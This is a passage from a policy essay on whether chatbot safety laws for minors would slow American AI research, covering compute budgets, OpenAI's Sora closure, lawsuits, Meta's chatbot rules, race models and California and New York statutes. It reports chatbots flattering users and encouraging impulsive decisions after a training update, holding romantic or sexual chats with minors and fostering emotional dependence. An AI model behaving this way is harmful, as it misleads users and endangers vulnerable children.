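| OpenAI, 2024 | $1.8 billion (31%) | $4 billion (69%) |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About half | About half |
| Anthropic, 2025 | About $2.7 billion (40%) | About $4.1 billion (60%) |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | Less than a third of $8.9 billion | Most of the $8.9 billion |

Epoch AI assembled OpenAI's 2024 figures and Anthropic's 2025 figures from press reports. The apparent fall in Anthropic's serving share may therefore come partly from the change of source. Serving also includes business customers, so consumers account for only some of it.

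If a chatbot rule freed some of the serving chips, researchers could probably use them. At OpenAI and at the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai, the final training run of a model takes only a small share of research compute, according to Epoch AI. In 2024, OpenAI used most of the rest for experiments, many of which can presumably run on a modest number of chips. But cloud companies run some serving chips on a developer's behalf, and the developer may be unable to switch those to research, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*.

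### Setting the chips against the revenue

Serving costs are high enough to change the earlier estimate of how lost revenue affects research. Epoch AI's *Can AI companies become profitable?* estimates that OpenAI took in about $6 billion from August to December 2025 and spent about $4 billion on compute for serving. On average, then, losing a dollar of sales would save about 67 cents in serving costs. This average combines subscribers with free users, who bring in little money but still use compute.

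To see how this affects research, suppose OpenAI has 100 chips, 50 for research and 50 for serving. Also suppose that ChatGPT's consumers use 25 of the serving chips, that minors account for a tenth of that use, and that a rule on romantic personas ends half of the minors' use. These numbers are all guesses. Minors' share of use is probably larger than the 5% of consumer spending assumed in the revenue estimate, because few 14-year-olds have a credit card.

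The rule frees 1.25 chips. By the revenue estimate, it also costs OpenAI 1.25% of its income. If the company cuts its compute by the same percentage, it gives up 1.25 chips. Research still has 50 chips, so the rule causes no delay.

This close balance is a coincidence. If investors keep covering the same deficit, OpenAI gives up only about 0.6 of a chip, and its research ends up three to five days ahead. If minors account for only 5% of consumer use, the rule frees half as many chips, and with the full cut in compute the delay returns to three to five days. Whether the rule speeds up or slows down research depends on numbers that only OpenAI knows, but under any of these guesses the effect is at most a few days.

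The freed chips are worth more while compute is scarce. *AI's compute wars* (Axios, April 2026) reported that the industry was not buying enough compute to meet demand, even though the largest cloud companies expected to invest nearly $700 billion that year. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter. About half of this was the expensive short-term compute described in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), so the company would presumably want some chips back.

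Chatbots could also help research by giving companies a reason to make models cheaper to run. That reason is strong for a company with a billion users. Training on checkable problems consists largely of running the model repeatedly to produce attempts, so a technique that halves the cost of a reply can also make an experiment cheaper. But business customers give companies the same incentive, and ChatGPT would still have an enormous audience without romantic personas for minors.

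### OpenAI closes Sora

OpenAI has given up a popular consumer product, Sora, to free up chips. The app, which made short videos from written descriptions, launched in September 2025 and reached the top of Apple's App Store. By the end of the year OpenAI was limiting free users to six videos a day. TechFinitive's *So long, Sora* quotes Sora's head, Bill Peebles: "Our GPUs are melting". (GPUs are the chips that run AI models.) Google imposed similar limits on its image generator, Nano Banana Pro, at about the same time.

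In March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would close Sora. The company wanted to concentrate its staff as well as its chips, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). It told CNN that it had to make trade-offs on products that need a lot of compute. Tangermann's *Slopped Out* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that executives were desperate to free compute for coding and business products built on their next model. They went ahead even though the closure disrupted a $1 billion deal with Disney.

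OpenAI was also pulling back from other consumer products. Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026) reports that it dropped plans to handle purchases inside ChatGPT, and that Fidji Simo, who ran its applications, told employees the company was pausing all "side quests" to focus on coding and business users. In the same month it halted ChatGPT's "adult mode", according to Sacra's *Why Sora failed*. Compute was probably not the main reason for that decision, since a text conversation needs far less of it than a video.

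Sora's closure shows that OpenAI's executives saw a popular consumer product as competing with the company's most important work. It doesn't prove that research gets the chips a consumer product gives up, because the freed chips seem to have gone first to coding and business products, which also earn money. CNN's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video app just months after launch* reports that the Sora team would keep studying how to simulate the physical world, in order to improve robots.

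### Which features are capabilities?

The Sora team's research continued without its app, but some consumer features are harder to separate from the model's capabilities. A rough test is whether a company would have to build the same feature for a customer who only wants work done, such as a bank or an army.

Agents that operate a computer pass this test easily. The model processes an image of the screen, selects where to click or what to type, checks the result and repeats. People might use the same ability to book a family holiday, process invoices or hack into a network. Consumers' use of agents can also improve later models, since OpenAI's terms let it train on what people do with Operator. Banning agents for everyone would therefore do real damage to both capability and diffusion, while requiring a parent's approval before a child's agent spends money would barely affect either.

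Companion chatbots and coding agents can also use much the same memory software. An agent that works on a program for several days has to keep notes on what it has tried, just as a companion has to keep notes to bring up its user's break-up later. But a company decides separately what the chatbot may remember, about whom and for how long. It can stop storing notes on teenagers' romantic relationships without weakening its coding agent's memory.

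The hard part of building a voice feature is understanding speech through noise and accents and replying quickly enough to keep a conversation going. A mechanic with both hands in an engine needs these abilities as much as a lonely teenager does. Whether the voice giggles or sounds like a girlfriend is a separate product decision.

A company can give a chatbot a persona with a few lines of hidden instructions, and deleting them takes no ability away from the model. But staying in character for a thousand messages requires the model to follow instructions over a very long stretch of text, which agents also have to do. An army might also want a model to play an enemy commander in a war game.

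Romantic features add memory and warmth to a chatbot's persona. They also draw on a skill that states care about, because someone who can read moods and win trust can recruit a spy or run a convincing fraud. A companion app could therefore, in principle, let a model practise persuasion. That is a poor reason to let it practise on minors, since a developer could study persuasion with consenting adults.

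Streak rewards fail the test completely. A streak counts the days in a row that someone has used an app, usually with a prize for keeping it going and a warning before it lapses. Ordinary software counts the days and sends the warning, so the model needn't be involved, and a bank would lose nothing if the feature were removed.

The strongest argument that consumer features and frontier capability overlap is that both depend on the same underlying model. In July 2025 the US Defense Department signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, all of which also sell chatbots to the public. In December it opened GenAI.mil, a service that offered a version of Google's Gemini to about three million soldiers and civilian staff, who use a chatbot much as anyone else does. If Google makes Gemini better at long conversations because ordinary users complain, the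 soldiers benefit too. If a law against fostering dependence made Google retrain Gemini to be less warm or less likely to prolong conversations, the military version could change as well.

That is a good reason to be careful with rules that affect training, but it doesn't apply to every chatbot feature. Developers can adjust one model for different customers. In 2025 Anthropic released Claude Gov, a set of models for national-security agencies that refuse less often when they handle classified material. A company that can do that can also give teenagers a version that won't flirt. A less flattering model might suit an army better, since an officer who asks whether a plan will work needs to hear about its flaws.

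The strength of the race argument against a law depends more on the law's wording than on the feature it names. A ban on any AI system keeping information about a user between sessions would affect office agents as well as companion chatbots, so the argument would have some force against it. A law that stopped companion chatbots from storing a minor's romantic conversations would not affect office agents.

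## Competition between companies for users

Companies keep launching features such as flirtatious personas and streak rewards, which add almost nothing to frontier capability, partly because a competitor might launch them first. Commercial competition therefore affects consumer chatbots directly. The competitors people have named have nearly always been other American companies.

### OpenAI's flattering update

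On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. The new version flattered people, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made the company's chat model flatter users too much. OpenAI trains its chat models with several reward signals, which score replies on different qualities, such as accuracy, safety or whether users like them. Some signals count for more than others. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had kept flattery in check.

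For example, suppose a frank reply scores 8 on the main training signal and 4 on users' ratings, while a flattering reply scores 6 and 9. The frank reply wins if only the main signal counts, but if users' ratings make up 30% of the total, the flattering reply wins by 6.9 to 6.8, and training pushes the model towards flattery.

The new version did well in OpenAI's automated tests. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their ratings and habits with everyone else's. Those users seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery that could have confirmed their impression. It trusted the users' response and launched, a decision it later called "the wrong call". By Sunday 27 April the flattery was obvious. Staff changed the model's hidden instructions that night and spent about a day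 restoring the previous version.

OpenAI mentions no rival in this account, so the case is weak evidence of a race of any kind. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January of that year, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he would bring some releases forward, but nothing connects that promise to the April update. The case is better evidence of how hard it is to withdraw a feature. OpenAI removed one that users had liked in testing, the removal took about a day, and ChatGPT went back to a model that was already good enough to sell.

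Pressure from Google later affected the same part of the training. In December 2025, after Google's Gemini 3 impressed reviewers, Altman declared a "code red" over ChatGPT. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that his memo called for better use of user signals.

### A week of testing

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. Their case, *Raine v. OpenAI*, contains the clearest claim that a company took risks with a chatbot because it feared a competitor. OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, told TIME that OpenAI "did a week of testing instead of months of testing" to beat Google's Gemini.

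Edelson told Fortune (2025) that the trial would examine whether OpenAI had rushed out a dangerous product "to try to win the AI race", by which he meant the race with Google. According to the law firm Tyson & Mendes, the family also alleges that OpenAI knew users' emotional reliance "meant market dominance" and that its valuation rose from $86 billion to $300 billion after GPT-4o's release. The increase is weak evidence of motive, since investors were paying more for most leading AI companies in that period.

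*Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), from a later suit, repeats the claim about testing. It alleges that Altman personally overruled his safety team, and it quotes an employee who complained that colleagues had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe. The quote comes from a July 2024 *Washington Post* report. OpenAI said at the time that it had not cut corners, though it admitted that the launch had been stressful for its staff.

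The tests in that report were mainly meant to catch catastrophic risks. If the allegation is true, competition between companies weakened the safety testing of a frontier model, which should worry people concerned with national security as much as it worries parents. It is less clear that more testing time would have helped Adam Raine. OpenAI says it still had no launch test for flattery a year later, so months of the same tests might also have missed the problem.

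OpenAI denies that it caused his death. In its November 2025 answer to the suit, it argued that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had got around its safeguards. OpenAI also filed transcripts of his chats under seal, and the family later chose to keep only some of them secret.

No court has decided who is right. In early 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy of San Francisco grouped the case with similar ones. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) gives the total as 13, and MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) gives it as 12. By 1 December the group had grown to 33, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

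*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 and eight more states sued on 14 October. The eight allege that OpenAI rushed releases without enough safety testing and tried to make people dependent through flattery and imitated emotion. Their complaints share lawyers and long identical passages, so they are closer to a single set of allegations than to eight separate investigations.

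### Meta's rules on chats with minors

In August 2025 Reuters obtained Meta's internal rules for its chatbots, which ran to more than 200 pages. Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows* reports that the rules permitted a bot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, said the passages were errors that contradicted its policies, and removed them.

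How the company came to offer such chats is more contested. The best evidence is internal messages that New Mexico's attorney general obtained for a lawsuit. *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026), a Reuters report carried by DZRH News, describes them. In January 2024 Meta's head of child safety policy objected to letting adults create romantic characters who were under 18. In March an employee wrote that safety staff had "pushed hard for parental controls", but that the chatbots' managers had refused, citing a decision by Mark Zuckerberg. Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global policy, asked whether sexual chats with teenagers were really what the company wanted its companions to be known for.

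None of the messages in the filing is by Zuckerberg. Some of them support Meta, since one employee reported that Zuckerberg wanted explicit conversations blocked for at least the younger teenagers and did not want adults to have romances with underage characters. Meta accuses the attorney general of cherry-picking. New Mexico has since won a jury verdict that Meta's platform broke consumer protection law (Bloomberg Law, *New Mexico AG Slams Meta’s Threat to Exit Over Age Verification*, 2026), but that verdict does not establish who made which decisions about the chatbots.

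Meta's executives also did not cite a rival to explain these choices in any of the messages Reuters described, but the press did. When Zuckerberg announced a team to build AI personas in February 2023, *Mark Zuckerberg wants A.I. ‘personas’ for your Facebook and Instagram accounts* (Prakash, 2023) presented the move as a scramble to keep up with ChatGPT. That August, Fortune (2023) compared his plans with My AI, Snapchat's chatbot.

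The *Wall Street Journal* came closer to explaining Meta's motive in April 2025, when it reported that Zuckerberg had pushed to loosen the chatbots' guardrails, with an exemption for romantic role play (summarised in Nusca, 2025, *Meta changes AI chatbots*). In *Zuckerberg’s AI Has Reportedly Been Horrifically Inappropriate With Children*, Tangermann writes that Zuckerberg had also scolded managers for moving too slowly, and wonders whether Meta was trying to keep up with OpenAI and Google. A letter from Senator Schatz's office (2025) cites reports that Meta's leaders thought safety measures had made the bots "boring".

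Employees told the *Journal* that Zuckerberg had said he missed out on Snapchat and TikTok and would not miss out on chatbots. TikTok belonged to ByteDance, a Chinese company, but he regretted losing teenagers' attention to a video app, and he could have regretted it just as much if the app had been American.

### xAI's companion and OpenAI's erotica

In July 2025 xAI added animated companions to its Grok app. The best known was Ani, an anime girl who flirted with users and became more sexual as they won her affection. Apple's App Store listed Grok as suitable for 12-year-olds at the time.

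A few weeks later an interviewer asked Altman to name a decision that was good for the world but bad for winning. He answered that OpenAI had not put a sexbot avatar in ChatGPT. He did not name xAI, but most listeners would probably have understood the reference. In October he announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults from December, saying that OpenAI wanted to treat adults like adults. The company then postponed the feature and halted it in March 2026.

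The dates are consistent with xAI having pushed OpenAI toward these features, but Altman never gave competition as his reason, and OpenAI backed away from them while Grok's companions were still a selling point. Neither company presented the features as a way to beat China.

### Why both companies launch

A simple game explains why companies might launch a feature that all of them would be better off without. Two companies, A and B, are each deciding whether to offer something risky, such as a romantic companion open to teenagers. Their profits, in invented units, depend on what both of them do:

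| | B holds back | B launches |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | A earns 10, B earns 10 | A earns 6, B earns 12 |
| A launches | A earns 12, B earns 6 | A earns 8, B earns 8 |

If B holds back, A earns 12 by launching and 10 by holding back. If B launches, A earns 8 by launching and 6 by holding back. A does better by launching in either case, and so does B. Both therefore launch and earn 8 each, although they could have earned 10 each by both holding back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A rule that forbids the feature to both companies raises each one's earnings from 8 to 10, in addition to the benefit to teenagers.

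These numbers would result, for example, if the feature won users worth 4 from the other company but cost 2 in moderation, lawsuits and bad publicity. If both companies launched it, the users they took from each other would cancel out, leaving each with only the cost.

If A and B are both American, together they earn 16 when they compete over the feature and 20 when a rule stops them, and they could spend some of the extra 4 on research. Under these assumptions, the rule leaves American AI companies richer, so the race argument is wrong about the direction of the effect.

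The companies might also hold back without a rule, since they compete month after month. A can hold back for as long as B does. If B launches, it gains 2 that month but loses 2 in every later month, because A launches too, so a patient B would hold back. This restraint is much harder to sustain with ten companies, or with a start-up that will run out of money by spring unless it grows. Competitors who openly agree on what not to sell also risk trouble under antitrust law.

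### When a common rule doesn't help

The game assumes that the feature only moves existing users between companies. But a romantic companion could attract lonely people who would otherwise never pay for a chatbot. If these new users bring each company another 3 when both launch, each earns 11, and the rule now costs each company 1. Companion chatbots probably do bring in some new paying users, so their makers may have honest commercial reasons to oppose a ban. The industry as a whole would then lose revenue under a ban, and the earlier estimates of how revenue affects research would apply, which came to a few days for a rule about minors.

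Enforcement also matters, because if A obeys the rule and B ignores it, A earns 6, less than the 8 it would have earned with no rule. Launching alone gains B only 2, so if the fine is 20, the rule deters B when regulators have more than a one-in-ten chance of catching it. Regulators can monitor OpenAI and Meta fairly easily, but an app with five employees and a new name every few months is harder to monitor.

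A Chinese competitor could affect consumer chatbot features by drawing users away from American companies. Talkie, a companion app from the Chinese company MiniMax, was among the most downloaded entertainment apps in the United States in 2024. If American companies obeyed a rule on chatbot romance with teenagers and Talkie didn't, some teenagers would presumably switch, and the American companies could fairly complain. But the remedy would be to enforce the rule against Talkie, which reaches most of its American users through Apple's and Google's app stores. An American rule can cover every app offered to American teenagers, wherever its developer is based, whereas a rule on training frontier models couldn't be enforced this way against a laboratory in Shanghai.

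A rule can also favour large companies. Suppose an age-check system costs every company 1 a year. A company that earns 10 when everyone holds back would keep 9, which is still more than it would earn in the free-for-all. A company a tenth of the size would earn only 1, and the age check would use up all its earnings. A big company that asks for regulation may therefore want to escape a harmful contest, reduce the number of competitors, or quite possibly both.

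### Meta's bargain with the states

In August 2026, Meta signed an agreement with much the same structure, though it covers social media rather than chatbots. The company settled claims by 52 attorneys general over harm to young people, without admitting wrongdoing. Meta (2026) puts the cost at about $18 billion over ten years and promises limits that only a parent can lift, such as a combined two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram. "When teens are restricted on one app, they simply move to another," the company says. The 6 in the game's table represents this shift.

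About $5.3 billion of Meta's settlement becomes due only if its rivals YouTube and TikTok adopt similar limits and each make a matching payment. Meta would then also reduce its daily allowance to one hour per app and start its night-time block at 10 p.m. instead of midnight.

*What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) also counts Snapchat's owner among the rivals. It describes a clause covering newcomers, evidently included because Meta's lawyers worried about future competitors. The condition can lapse if a similar app gains at least 5 million teenage users who spend half an hour a day on it for four months.

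Suspicion of Meta's enthusiasm for common standards is sensible, because the company gains if its competitors have to pay billions of dollars. New Mexico's attorney general also says in *Meta’s $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections* (Gioino, 2026) that the deal is weaker than what his state had already won. Still, one of those competitors, TikTok, is of Chinese origin, and the states responded by seeking the same limits for it rather than excusing Instagram so that it could compete.

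### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents the best-known model of race pressure in AI. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, a much bigger undertaking than building companions. Each team has a capability level, *c*, and chooses a level of care, *s*, between 0 and 1. Care slows a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s*, and otherwise there is a disaster for everyone.

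A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team wins safely. Here *e* stands for enmity, or how much a team would hate to see another team win. At *e* = 0, a team values another team's safe win as much as its own, and at *e* = 1, it considers that win as bad as a disaster.

With two teams that know each other's capabilities, the result takes only a few lines. Say the leader is ahead by Δ and takes care *s*. The follower can just overtake it by taking Δ less care, which gives the follower a payoff of *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − *e*)*s*. The most care the leader can take without tempting the follower to overtake is the level at which these are equal:

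*s* = Δ / *e*

If the lead (Δ) is larger than the enmity between teams (*e*), the leader can be completely careful. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's level of care is 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%. If enmity rises to 1, care falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also find that adding teams can increase the danger, and that teams can be worse off when they know how capable the others are, because a team that knows exactly how close its rival is can work out how much care it has to give up.

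The model fits frontier capability and the geopolitical race fairly well, since it assumes a single prize and a disaster that hurts the winner too. It fits chatbots less well, and most of the differences make chatbots look worse. A chatbot company can make money without coming first, which should ease the competition a little. But when a companion chatbot harms a teenager, the teenager and the family suffer, whereas in the model even a reckless team suffers from the disaster it causes. Without lawsuits or fines, a chatbot company bears little of the damage. It can also see exactly what its rivals offer by downloading their apps on launch day.

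The formula also suggests that race talk does most damage when it describes the other side as an enemy, because this raises enmity (*e*) and lowers the care that the leader takes. American officials presumably feel far more enmity towards a Chinese victory than OpenAI's staff feel towards one by Google. This is a reason for caution in using the race with China to argue against rules on frontier AI, where a disaster would be worst.

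### Character.AI holds back first

In the two-company game, a company that gives up a popular feature on its own ends up worse off. Character.AI, a start-up whose customers talk to invented characters, did this in 2025 while facing lawsuits from families, including one over the suicide of a 14-year-old boy in Florida. On 29 October it announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November and limit them to two hours a day until then. It offered them other activities in the app, such as making interactive stories.

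Character.AI had about 20 million monthly users and said that fewer than a tenth were minors, though some teenagers lie about their ages. Its chief executive, Karandeep Anand, expected some minors to leave and annualised revenue to reach about $50 million by the end of the year. The company is private and publishes no accounts, so outsiders can estimate only a rough upper limit on the revenue it lost because of the ban. If minors were a tenth of users, spent as much as adults and all left, it would have lost about $5 million a year. It could lose more in future revenue, since a 15-year-old who moves to another app may stay there.

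Meta barred teenagers from its own AI companions in January 2026 until it could build a new version, and OpenAI dropped its plans for erotica two months later. No law then in force required any of these companies to go so far. Lawsuits and public anger had changed the payoffs in the game. If they raise the cost of the feature from 2 to 5, a company that launches alone earns 9, less than the 10 it gets by holding back, so it has no incentive to launch alone even without an agreement between rivals. Companies that had not yet been sued would be slower to calculate these payoffs correctly, which is one argument for the legal duties that legislators have since added.

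Character.AI had almost no frontier capability to lose. It stopped training its own large models after a 2024 deal in which Google paid a reported $2.7 billion to license its technology and hire its founders. One of them, Noam Shazeer, went on to help lead work on Gemini. The $5 million Character.AI might have lost by excluding minors is about 0.01% of OpenAI's annual revenue.

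## What chatbot safety laws require and what they cost

California and New York have since legally required limits like the ones Character.AI and Meta adopted voluntarily, and companies have to pay engineers, lawyers and auditors to comply. If that work takes enough money or staff away from model development, a chatbot law could slow frontier research even if the company loses no users.

### What the laws demand

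California started with mild requirements. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires a company to say that a companion chatbot is not human if a reasonable person might think otherwise. The company must also have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which includes referring suicidal users to a crisis line. When it knows that a user is a minor, it must take reasonable measures against sexual images and remind the user every three hours to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000.

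Governor Gavin Newsom signed a much stricter law, SB 1119, on 10 September 2026. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that the law commemorates Adam Raine and was one of 13 child-safety bills Newsom signed that day. The statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), replaces the older law's special duties towards known minors. Companies must find out users' ages or give everyone the protections meant for children.

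Most of the other duties start in July 2027. Unless a parent changes the settings, a minor's chatbot must not remember earlier conversations or send push notifications, and it must limit use to one hour at a time and two hours a day. The memory rule is looser for 16- and 17-year-olds. The company must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from expressing romantic interest in a child, claiming to be conscious, encouraging emotional reliance, or flattering the child excessively. It must assess the risks to children before it releases a new or substantially changed chatbot, and from 2029 it must hire independent auditors. Prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one.

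New York's law is shorter and in places harsher. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January. LaCasse calls this a short turnaround in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) lists 12 kinds of feature that companies may not offer minors. A chatbot may not suggest that it is human or has feelings, give personal opinions, flatter the user or ask unprompted questions about the user's emotions. It also may not use personal information that a minor shared more than 12 hours ago or in an earlier session. The state's attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation.

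Two federal bills would apply nationwide. The GUARD Act would ban AI companions for minors and impose criminal penalties on companies whose chatbots engage in sexually explicit conduct with minors, according to *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), from the senator's office. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 30 April. The CHATBOT Act would give parents "family accounts" to control their children's use and require companies to make the most protective settings the default. The Senate Commerce Committee also approved that bill unanimously, according to its announcement, *Cruz, Schatz’s CHATBOT Act Advances to the Senate Floor*.

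In 2025, Ted Cruz championed a moratorium on state AI laws as a way to beat China. He also wrote the CHATBOT Act with the Democrat Brian Schatz, and says it "helps ensure America leads the world in developing and deploying AI responsibly." But at the end of October, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) still described Congress as doing little to regulate AI.

### Where the work happens

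A company can meet most of these duties without touching the model:

| Duty towards minors | Law or bill | Where the company does the work |
|---|---|---|
| Find out users' ages | SB 1119, New York, GUARD | Sign-up and age checks |
| Give parents controls | SB 1119, CHATBOT | Accounts and settings |
| Limit time and notifications | SB 1119 | Ordinary app software |
| Disclose that the chatbot is not human | SB 243, SB 1119, GUARD | Ordinary app software |
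| Limit memory | SB 1119, New York | Memory software |
| Respond to suicidal users | SB 243, SB 1119 | Filters, sometimes training |
| Prevent romantic or sexual conversations | SB 1119, New York, GUARD | Instructions and filters, sometimes training |
| Avoid flattery and claims of emotion | SB 1119, New York | Instructions and filters, often training |
| Restrict the use of minors' data | SB 1119 | Choice of training data |
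| Assess risks and hire auditors | SB 1119 | Testing and paperwork |

California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026) confirms that flattery comes partly from feedback training. That makes it the hardest to fix from outside. A company can still try a filter, in which a second, smaller model scores each reply for flattery before a minor sees it. If the score is too high, the app discards the reply and has the main model try again. If minors account for a tenth of a chatbot's use and the app has to redo one reply in twenty, the company needs about 0.5% more compute, plus whatever the small model uses.

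A filter like this will miss things, so a careful company would probably also retrain the model. It can retrain only a version for minors and leave the adult, business and military versions alone. OpenAI already sends users it believes to be under 18 to a separate service, ChatGPT for Teens. Its rules for under-18s prohibit romance, encouragement of emotional dependence and claims to be human, according to *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety* (O'Leary, 2026). OpenAI had therefore done a good part of the work before California required it, so the law adds only the cost of the rest.

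SB 1119 limits a company's use of a child's personal information to purposes such as providing the service, keeping users safe and obeying the law. That probably rules out training new models on a minor's identifiable chats, though a company might argue that anonymised ones are allowed. Losing those chats would hardly matter to a company with as many adult users as OpenAI.

New York's law lets a court order the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and "any algorithm trained in such data". In principle, a company could lose a frontier model because it trained the model on unlawfully obtained chats with New York minors. This is the only remedy in these laws that could seriously damage frontier capability with a single order. But a court would have to decide that destroying a model worth billions was proportionate, which seems unlikely, and a company can avoid the risk by leaving New York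 minors' chats out of its training data.

### Checks before release

SB 1119's risk assessment is the duty most like a rule on frontier models. A company must complete it before releasing any update that "materially changes" a chatbot's functionality or performance, which would presumably include putting a new frontier model in ChatGPT. But the company does the assessment itself and needs nobody's approval, whereas Baidu had to wait about six months for officials to clear Ernie Bot.

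The audits could cause longer delays, because an outside auditor might take weeks. From 2029, a company will need an audit before it launches a new companion chatbot, and before it releases an updated version if its own assessment shows a greater risk to children.

Those weeks would come after training, and the company's researchers could use the model in the meantime. Employers could also use it, because the law exempts chatbots that an organisation offers only to its own staff for work. A company that admits no minors is not subject to the assessments or audits. It is less clear whether a company that admits minors could release a new model to adults first.

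Suppose the checks delay a new model worldwide by two weeks, and the model would have raised consumer revenue by 10%. A company that gets half its revenue from consumers would lose about 0.2% of a year's revenue. This would set research back by less than a day, according to the earlier formula for converting a smaller budget into a delay.

### A Chinese chatbot has the same duties

These laws apply based on where the user is. California's law covers anyone who makes a companion chatbot available to a user in the state. New York's attorney general can act against a person "within or outside the state", but the law doesn't cover conversations with users who are physically outside New York. If a 15-year-old in San Diego uses Talkie, its Chinese owner MiniMax has the same duties under California's law as OpenAI would. Neither law gives OpenAI duties towards a 15-year-old in Brazil.

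Open-weight models are an exception. When someone downloads a Chinese model and runs it on a home computer, no company provides the chatbot, so nobody sets a time limit or checks for flattery. But if a start-up in Texas offers the same model as an app, the start-up has to obey the law. A teenager with a good graphics card could escape these rules, but few will go to the trouble, and those who do won't pay a Chinese company for the model.

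Chatbot safety laws could put young American companion-chatbot companies at some disadvantage, even though their Chinese competitors have the same duties. A start-up that sells only to Americans has to comply for all its customers, while a Chinese company with most of its users in Asia has to comply for only a small part of its business. OpenAI is less exposed because a large share of ChatGPT's users live abroad.

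### The case against the laws

Opponents of chatbot safety laws have better arguments than the race with China. One is the number of state bills. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, counts nearly 100 on chatbots as of August 2026. Many will fail, but a company's lawyers have to track them all.

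One of ITIF's main objections is to age checks, because a company has to check adults as well to find the minors. Some adults have no government ID, and others don't want to link their identity to conversations about their health or marriage. New York's law reduces this problem by requiring at least one method that either needs no government ID or lets the user stay anonymous to the company. ITIF prefers a "child flag" that parents set once on a device and that apps check for.

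California has chosen a similar approach. From 2027, parents will be able to record a child's age on a phone or computer, which will send apps one of four age brackets without identifying the child. The basic age check should be cheap because an app only has to read that signal.

ITIF also complains that legislators fail to distinguish companions from general assistants. California's definition covers a system that is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", and the Assembly committee's staff accept that this can include ChatGPT and Gemini. New York's definition is broader and covers nearly any generative system that holds an ongoing conversation. It exempts tools for research or technical assistance only if they cannot respond on other topics. A coding assistant that can also discuss a break-up therefore counts as a companion in New York, at least when a 17-year-old uses it at home.

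Laws this broad can do harm even if they never slow a frontier model. TechNet, a trade association, told the California committee that a limit of two hours a day might not suit a 17-year-old using an assistant for school work. New York's limit on memory could be worse because the text, as the legislature passed it, has no exception for safety. If a girl tells a chatbot on Monday that she has thought about killing herself, the law would bar it from using that information on Tuesday. California's law is surely better on this point, since it exempts information needed to keep a child safe.

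The objection about liability is strongest against New York. California requires "reasonable measures" against excessive flattery, while New York bans features that flatter minors at all. No company can guarantee that a language model will never flatter a minor. Suppose New York teenagers receive a million replies a day from one chatbot, and one reply in 10,000 is flattering. If each flattering reply drew the maximum penalty as a separate violation, the company would owe $2.5 million a day, or more than $900 million a year. The company's lawyers must plan for that possibility, even though a court might well treat the whole feature as one violation and a prosecutor would have to seek such a sum. ITIF expects companies to block helpful conversations about mental health or sexuality out of fear.

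ITIF makes a similar complaint about the Kids Online Safety Act, which the House passed in June as part of the KIDS Act. That bill would give services a general duty to prevent harm to minors, and ITIF thinks such vague wording will lead to expensive and frivolous lawsuits.

The American Innovators Network, which represents start-ups, told the California committee that risk assessments and audits would cost its members disproportionately. OpenAI can spread the cost of an age-check system over a billion users, while a start-up may have only 10,000. In partial response, the legislature exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue from the audits until 2032, though they still have to do the risk assessments.

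### Putting prices on the duties

In 2023, the trial court hearing the adult-film industry's challenge to a Texas age-verification law found that commercial age checks cost at least $40,000 per 100,000 users, or 40 cents each. At that rate, OpenAI would pay about $24 million in one-time costs to check every resident of California and New York, about 59 million people. That is 0.03% of its annual costs, which are about $84 billion at the third quarter's rate.

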